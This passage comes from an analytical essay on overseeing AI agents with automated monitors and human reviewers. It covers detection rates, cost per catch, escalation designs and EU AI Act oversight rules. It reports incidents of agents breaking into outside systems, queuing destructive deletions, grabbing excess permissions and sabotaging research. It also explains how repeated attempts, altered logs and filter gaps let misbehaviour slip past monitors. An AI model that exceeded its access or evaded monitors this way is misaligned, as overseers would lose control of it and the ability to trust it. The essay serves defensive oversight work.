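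A first stage that uses little compute misses fewer cases when it looks for something the harm requires. Anthropic used this approach to search for cases where Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. No agent could have reached an outside system without a connection, so the first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of one, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed.

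The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is some reassurance that the search did not miss many serious incidents, but four known cases are a small test. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The test is also weaker because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like before it ran the search.

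### Blocking first and calling a person later

In the designs described so far, a flag leads to more checking. In auto mode for Anthropic's Claude Code, the monitor instead blocks the action immediately, and a person is told only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the session at that point.

The limit filters out nearly all random errors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a monitor would block three ordinary actions in a row by chance about once in 16 million tries, and would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 ordinary actions on average. Real errors aren't independent, because a monitor that misclassifies a harmless request will probably block the next version of it too. Even so, a call after repeated blocks should be far more informative than a routine permission prompt, and the user has an obvious reason to take it seriously.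 Anthropic's post doesn't give figures for how often these calls happen or how well users handle them.

The drawback of calling a person only after three blocks is that the agent gets more attempts. Suppose an agent keeps trying to do something its user wouldn't allow, and the monitor has an 83% chance of blocking each attempt, the same as its block rate on Anthropic's set of real overeager actions. If its verdicts are independent, the chance that it blocks all three attempts is 0.83³, or about 57%. In the other 43% of cases, at least one attempt goes through before anyone is called. If the monitor gives the same verdict each time, the risk stays closer to the original 17%. For irreversible actions, a company might prefer to call a person after the first block.

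Work that one agent hands to another needs extra checks. The first agent writes the instructions for its helper, and the monitor watching the helper sees those instructions in place of the user's, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic's system checks the task before the helper receives it, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user wanted. When the helper finishes, the system reviews all of the helper's actions and attaches a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

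### Looking at what the monitors passed over

None of these designs can recover a case that the first stage lets through. To catch those cases, people need to read some unflagged work, usually chosen by the random sampling described earlier. At the imagined company, though, sampling is useful mainly for spotting large new problems and adds hardly any catches. Each day, nearly 99,000 transcripts go unflagged and two of them are bad, so reviewers who read 100 a day at random would read a bad one about every 500 days. If they recognised 60% of the misbehaviour they saw, they would catch one every two years or so.

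The flagged transcripts that the second monitor clears are a much better place to look, because each is about 60 times as likely to contain misbehaviour as an unflagged one. The monitor clears about 951 of them a day, 1.2 of which contain misbehaviour. If reviewers read 100 a day, they would come across a bad transcript about every eight days and recognise one about every two weeks. A few months of this reading would also show the company what kinds of misbehaviour the second monitor tends to miss.

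### Does adding a person help?

In tests on agents, *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For more evidence on combined systems, we have to look at other fields.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to make things worse when the AI alone was better.

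This evidence comes from other settings, mostly tasks in which a person sees the AI's suggestion and gives a final answer, but it fits what little we know about agents. A monitor that is much better than people at recognising visibly dangerous commands probably shouldn't need their agreement before it blocks one. People have more to add when they have information the monitor lacks, such as what a user meant by a vague request.

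MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, shows that triage can work well under good conditions. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a system in which an AI scored the images first. Most images in the AI group then went to one radiologist, while those with the highest scores went to two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group.

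A system like this could save work by missing cancers, so the important result is how many appeared between screenings. In figures *The Lancet* published in January 2026, the AI group had 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women and the ordinary screening group had 1.76. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both.

Companies that run agents can't expect the same result. In the trial, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those the AI scored as low-risk, whereas nobody at the imagined company looks at 99.9% of the transcripts. The researchers also learned from later diagnoses which cancers the screening had missed, while a company may never find out about the misbehaviour it missed. Unlike a tumour, an agent may also change its behaviour in response to being monitored. A company can still borrow the trial's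 design by randomly assigning agent sessions to two review systems, planting the same mix of bad cases in each, and comparing how many each one catches.

### How triage goes wrong

Reviewers can start to follow the monitor instead of checking it. If they confirm everything it flags, the imagined company will act on 57 cases a day, 50 of them innocent, and complaints should soon expose the problem. Dismissing flags by habit is harder to notice. A reviewer who dismissed all 57 without reading them would be right 88% of the time, and a manager who looked only at accuracy or speed might be pleased.

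A monitor's explanation can also mislead a conscientious reviewer, as the wrong reasons from Kezendirane's small model might have done. A company can measure this by showing the same planted cases to two groups of reviewers, only one of which sees the monitor's score and explanation. If reviewers catch a case only when the monitor has explained it correctly, they are adding little judgement of their own. The company should also include some innocent cases with confident but wrong explanations, to see how many reviewers accept them.

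Flags can also arrive faster than reviewers can read them. Suppose the company's reviewers can read 50 flagged transcripts a day and 57 arrive. After a month, 210 will be waiting, which is more than four days' work. If the team keeps up by closing seven randomly chosen flags a day unread, the formula gains another factor of 50/57, and the daily catch falls from 4.1 to 3.6. The team can detect an overload by tracking the age of the oldest unread flag, the share of flags closed unread, and any fall in the time spent on each case.

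*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change at Meta roughly doubled in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and a falling share of changes got a timely review. Meta responded with a system that runs each change through a series of filters, including fixed rules, a learned risk score and a review by a language model. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put about 331,000 of them into use.

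Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of that difference could come from selection, because the system was designed to accept changes that looked low-risk. To find out whether automated review was as safe as human review, Meta would need to send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers. The results also concern ordinary mistakes in code. An agent trying to get harmful code through would have a reason to make it look low-risk, so a company can't assume that the same filters would catch a scheming agent.

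A later filter can discard a true alarm without anyone noticing, because the first monitor's test results still look good. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the remaining filters and reach a person. The imagined company would likewise report that its monitor flags 80% of attacks, when reviewers receive only 68% and confirm 41%. Planting test cases at the start and recording where each one drops out would show how many are lost at each stage.

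All the stages can also fail together if they read the same record and an agent has altered it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that current agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. But Rein argues that companies should treat anything an agent produces as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as other critical security systems. Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers couldn't change the logs, which their system stored where agents had no access.

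Finally, a company has to stop the misbehaviour it catches. In one case that Rein cites, an OpenAI agent had reached a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. There may have been good reasons for the delay, such as working out what the agent was doing. Still, the monitor and the queue took less than 20 minutes of a nearly three-hour response, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. A company can find delays like this by rehearsing the whole response and checking who has the authority to shut an agent down at night.

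### Judging the whole system

Someone outside a company can't use the monitor's detection rate alone to work out what the triage system catches. GovAI recommends that AI companies report four measurements and make sure the tests behind them are realistic. The right-hand column shows what each recommendation would involve at the imagined company.

| GovAI's recommendation | At the imagined company |
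|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that are monitored, for each type of deployment | 100% of transcripts, if no team runs agents outside the system |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review | 68% |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | 60% |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Hours or days, depending on the queue |
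| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that might occur | Base them on recent sessions and incidents |

The company could measure the middle two with a modest number of planted cases. If it planted 200 attacks, it would expect about 136 to reach reviewers and about 82 to be escalated. The overall detection rate would be 41%, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 48%. That is precise enough to show that the system misses roughly half of the attacks it is tested on, which a headline figure of 80% would hide. The result would depend on the planted attacks resembling real ones, which is the hardest of the five recommendations to check.

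The first recommendation matters because the formula also includes coverage. If 10% of sessions bypass the monitor and misbehaviour is equally common everywhere, the company's overall detection rate falls from 41% to 37%. It could fall much further if misbehaviour is concentrated in the unmonitored sessions.

Gaps in coverage have already caused problems. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic found that set only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. METR also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began its tests. OpenAI now monitors every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as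 GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo Research wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and directly test companies' claims about their monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that a company's monitoring should satisfy. One is that monitors run wherever the company uses agents internally. Another is that the monitors would detect agents that began to operate inside the company outside its control. A third is that the company can trust the monitors themselves, which is uncertain because developers often build them from their own internal models.

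These claims go further than GovAI's reporting, because planted attacks can't establish trust. The proposal considers only whether a company would notice an agent that undermined its monitoring and would disclose the incident properly. It deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking. A company that passed could still notice the agent too late to prevent the damage.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its monitoring after the fact and the measures that block actions, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes, together make catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment unlikely. METR assessed this argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, one of the few outside judgements of a company's whole case. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on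 the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the safeguards or the models' training.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

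Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. An argument that rests on a model's limited abilities has to be made again for each more capable model. If a later model no longer has those limits, the case will have to rely more on the monitors and reviewers.

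## Dividing a budget between people and monitors

The imagined company's triage system catches about 4 of each day's 10 bad transcripts. To decide whether more money should go to its reviewers or its monitors, the company needs to know what it pays for each catch now and what it would pay for the next one:

cost per confirmed catch = (cost of people + cost of monitors) / bad cases that reviewers correctly confirm

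The company has to count costs and catches over the same period, so it should spread the one-off cost of building a monitor, for example, over the time it expects to use the monitor.

### What people cost

A company pays to recruit and train reviewers, for every hour they spend on a case, and to recruit and train replacements when they leave. The hours are usually the largest expense. Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors 90 minutes for each research record, not counting time spent writing reports or waiting for experiments to finish. Only 17 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records fully identified a major flaw.

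Each correct flag takes many more hours of auditing when sabotage is rare. At the 1% sabotage rate considered earlier, it would take about 270 hours, not counting time spent investigating false flags.

Companies don't seem to publish what they pay people to review agent transcripts, so we assume that an hour of reading costs the imagined company $100, including breaks, holidays and overheads. A company with a different figure can scale the reading costs up or down.

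### What monitors cost

Monitors need labelled data, engineering, computing power for every case, and retesting after every change. Their false alarms also take up people's time.

Computing is the easiest of these to price. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a small model meant for high-volume work at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If the imagined company's transcripts average 50,000 tokens and the monitor writes 1,000 tokens about each, one check costs about half a cent and all 100,000 cost $550 a day. The company would still have to test how well the model detects misbehaviour.

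Above 100,000 tokens, the price per token is five times higher. If every transcript had 200,000 tokens, reading each one whole would cost about $10,250 a day, while reading each in three parts would cost about $2,150. But splitting transcripts can increase misses and false alarms. A false alarm that takes a reviewer 30 minutes costs $50, as much as the computing for about 9,000 of the shorter transcripts.

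For this reason, a company that compares monitors by their computing costs can easily choose the wrong one. The tuned rules that Zhang and colleagues put in front of a language model cut its token use by 69%. This would save about $240 on 100,000 runs at Haiku 5.5's prices, with the full discount for text the model has already processed. The false-alarm rate also fell by 5.9 percentage points. At 100,000 mostly harmless runs a day, reviewers would have about 5,900 fewer false alarms to read, which would save $295,000. However, that drop comes from only 4 of the 68 harmless test runs, so the real saving could be much smaller. The researchers also used a larger model than Haiku.

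A deep investigation costs far more than routine monitoring. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of model time, covered by free credits, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. The investigation also needed unusual access to computing. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators' limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by their last visit. Still, paying people $100 an hour to read the transcripts instead would have cost about $6 million.

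### The imagined company's bill

If people spent 90 minutes on each of the company's 100,000 daily transcripts, they would need 150,000 hours a day. The company would need 18,750 people reading for eight hours each, which would cost $15 million a day. Judging only the 57 transcripts that both monitors flag, at 30 minutes each, takes about 28 hours.

The company needs about ten reviewers to cover those 28 hours a day. The agents work every day of the year, but a reviewer might work 220 days and read carefully for five hours on each.

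The table gives a possible daily bill. Apart from the price of the first monitor's computing, the amounts are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor's computing | 100,000 transcripts at Haiku 5.5's price | $550 |
| Second monitor's computing | 1,008 transcripts at $1 each | $1,000 |
| Engineering, labelled data and retesting | $1.1 million a year | $3,000 |
| Reviewers' reading | 28.4 hours at $100 | $2,840 |
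| Recruiting and training replacements | Three a year at $25,000 each | $200 |
| Total | | $7,590 |

At 4.1 confirmed catches a day, each catch costs about $1,900. Computing makes up only a fifth of the total cost. About $2,500 of the reading cost goes to false alarms, so better monitors would reduce spending on reviewers' pay.

Without the second monitor, reviewers would have to read all 1,008 flagged transcripts, at a cost of $50,400 a day. If they still recognised 60% of the misbehaviour, they would confirm 4.8 cases instead of 4.1. Each additional catch would cost about $65,000, so removing the second monitor makes sense only if a typical miss does more damage than that.

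### Comparing improvements

Suppose the company could improve one part of the system without raising any false-alarm rate.

| Improvement | Confirmed catches a day | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | – |
| Reviewers recognise 75% instead of 60% | 5.1 | 25% |
| First monitor detects 90% instead of 80% | 4.6 | 12.5% |
| Second monitor keeps 95% of real cases instead of 85% | 4.6 | 12% |

Because the stages' detection rates multiply, raising any one of them by a tenth, whether from 60% to 66% or from 80% to 88%, raises the overall detection rate by a tenth. The next dollar should therefore go to the stage where a proportional gain costs least. Reviewers have the most room for such a gain because their rate is the lowest.

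Improving the reviewers would add about 372 catches a year, and improving the first monitor would add about 186. If each improvement cost $200,000 a year, the company would pay about $540 per extra catch from the reviewers and $1,070 per extra catch from the monitor. Improving the monitor would be the better buy only if it cost less than half as much as improving the reviewers.

But the company can't be sure that training would raise recognition to 75%, since nobody has tested training for this work in a controlled trial. If training had only a 40% chance of producing the full improvement and otherwise did nothing, the expected gain would be 0.4 catches a day. A monitor upgrade sure to add 0.5 catches a day would then be better at the same price.

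The company could reduce this uncertainty by running a trial. If a trained group and an untrained group of reviewers each judged about 150 planted cases, the trial would usually detect an improvement from 60% to 75%. It would need more cases if reviewers differed greatly from one another. Reading all 300 cases at 30 minutes each would cost $15,000, which is small compared with the $200,000 a year the company would commit afterward.

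The company could also raise the first monitor's detection rate without any engineering by lowering its threshold. If this raised detection from 80% to 90% and doubled the false-alarm rate to 2%, the second monitor would process 1,000 more transcripts, the reviewers would read about 51 more, and each extra catch would cost about $6,900.

### When the better investment changes

The cost of a catch depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. With 100 bad transcripts a day instead of 10, and the same error rates, the company would pay about $260 per confirmed catch. With one a day, it would pay about $17,900, because reviewers would still have to read 50 false alarms.

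When misbehaviour is rare, it may therefore be better to cut false alarms than to raise detection. Halving the first monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% would save the company about $1,750 a day in reading and computing costs. Training reviewers to recognise 75% of cases would save no money directly but would add one catch a day at the current base rate. If both projects cost the same, training is worth more only when the average catch prevents more than about $1,700 of harm.

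The next table shows how that break-even point changes. Above the amount shown, better-trained reviewers are worth more than halving the first monitor's false alarms.

| Bad transcripts a day | First monitor's false-alarm rate is 1% | First monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,200 | $1,700 |
| 10 | $1,700 | $170 |
| 100 | $170 | $17 |

If the average catch prevents $5,000 of harm, the company should train its reviewers when there are 10 bad transcripts a day, but improve the monitor when there is only one. If the monitor's false-alarm rate is already 0.1%, the company should train the reviewers in both cases.

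The average cost per catch can be misleading when a few cases cause most of the damage. A system that catches many clumsy file deletions but misses every data leak could have a low cost per catch. The company should calculate the cost separately for its most serious kinds of misbehaviour, even though it will have fewer cases to base those figures on.

### The case for monitors and the case for people

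People who favour monitors usually start with the amount of work. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and notes that human approval isn't always recommended. Zhang and colleagues add that one agent can produce dozens of records within seconds, and that hundreds may run at once. Anthropic argues that monitors are also steadier, and its own monitor's flat detection rate in the tester study supports this.

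Shenoy and colleagues think automated auditing may be an important way to check more research, since a company can run many audits without using much of its experts' time. They add that the company must either be able to trust the AI auditors or design a system that stays safe even if the auditors are untrustworthy.

The strongest argument for human reviewers is that they are independent of the models they review. Hall and Thompson ask whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, a question they have only begun to study. METR's experience with analysis agents that adopted the attackers' point of view gives this concern some support. Hall and Thompson don't oppose monitors, though, and think models will inevitably have to oversee other models.

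People also label the cases that monitors depend on, and they can notice problems that nobody described in advance. A company that cut all its reviewers would have no way to check whether its monitor still worked. These are reasons to employ skilled people, but not to have them approve every action.

Accountability is a separate reason to spend on people, because someone has to answer for the decision to keep using an agent or to stop it. The cost per catch doesn't reflect this, and in some settings the law decides the matter.

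### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

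The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The companies must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

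These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set two starting dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The duties for these uses were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. They generally apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

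Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose and how a company uses it. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that tidies a software project probably isn't. An agent that works for a power company isn't automatically high-risk. The 2026 amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component", which helps determine which systems are high-risk, and excludes systems whose only purpose is automation or efficiency. All companies that provide or use AI, even those with no high-risk systems, have a milder duty to support their staff's knowledge of AI.

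A company with a high-risk agent therefore can't spend its whole oversight budget on software, even if its monitor detects misbehaviour much better than any person. But Article 26 sets no minimum for the number of reviewers or the detection rate, and it lets companies organise their own resources. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

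The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to costly experiments, but it doesn't settle which kind regulators will use. Results on planted cases would be much better evidence of competence than a chart, and a well-run company would already have them.

### Rules for three settings

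For routine coding commands, the monitor should decide what to allow, and people should spend their time checking and improving it. A developer who answers 200 approval prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each loses about 33 minutes, worth $55 at the imagined company's rate. By comparison, Anthropic says its monitor uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and Anthropic has stopped charging most Claude Code users for them.

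Anthropic also reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. They chose to use it, so the monitor may not have caused the whole difference. The monitor also still interrupts some work. At Gusto, which adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. Checking a sample of those blocks, along with any misses that users report, would be a good use of reviewers' time.

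For high-stakes infrastructure, a monitor should check every change, and a qualified person should also approve any change that could do serious, irreversible damage. Inside Anthropic, a monitor stopped an agent that had queued deletions affecting hundreds of processors running training jobs. In another case, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control.

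Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how carefully the reviewers look. Suppose a company makes 20 such changes a day, one in 1,000 would cause a disaster, and the monitor misses 17% of those. Reviewing each change for 30 minutes would cost $365,000 a year. If reviewers caught half of what the monitor missed, they would prevent a disaster about every 19 months, at roughly $590,000 each. If they caught only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands its monitor missed, each prevented disaster would cost about $5.9 million.

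The company should therefore send reviewers few changes, give them the full context and the authority to refuse, and measure what they catch. It can also set fixed rules against actions that an agent should never take. Anthropic's monitor, for example, is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

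To find hidden flaws in research, a company should start with audits by strong models, then use people to check the leads and repeat the most important experiments. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, two audits of each sabotaged record by either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 at least partly identified 17 of the 33 flaws. All 55 human audits together found the same number and took up to 82.5 hours of active work, or $8,250 at $100 an hour.

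Combining different models may also help. GPT-5.6 Sol paired with either Astra or Fable 5.1 scored 56.6% on the major flaws, slightly above the 52.0% for a person paired with Fable 5.1, provided that someone can pick out the correct leads.

Checking those leads could cost more than producing them. On the sabotaged records, the nine AI auditors made 191 suggestions that matched a planted flaw and 876 that didn't. If each suggestion took an hour to check, the company would spend about $560 for every match. It would spend far more per match if most of its projects were honest, because leads from honest projects would uncover no sabotage, though some might reveal ordinary mistakes worth fixing.

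More audits of the same kind won't necessarily find the best-hidden flaws. Neither people nor models identified any part of the sabotage in the attacks the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch. For projects whose conclusions matter most, Shenoy and colleagues suggest having a weaker model repeat the experiment without seeing the original results, then using its findings in the audit. They haven't tested this, so a company should try it on a few projects with known flaws before paying for it routinely.
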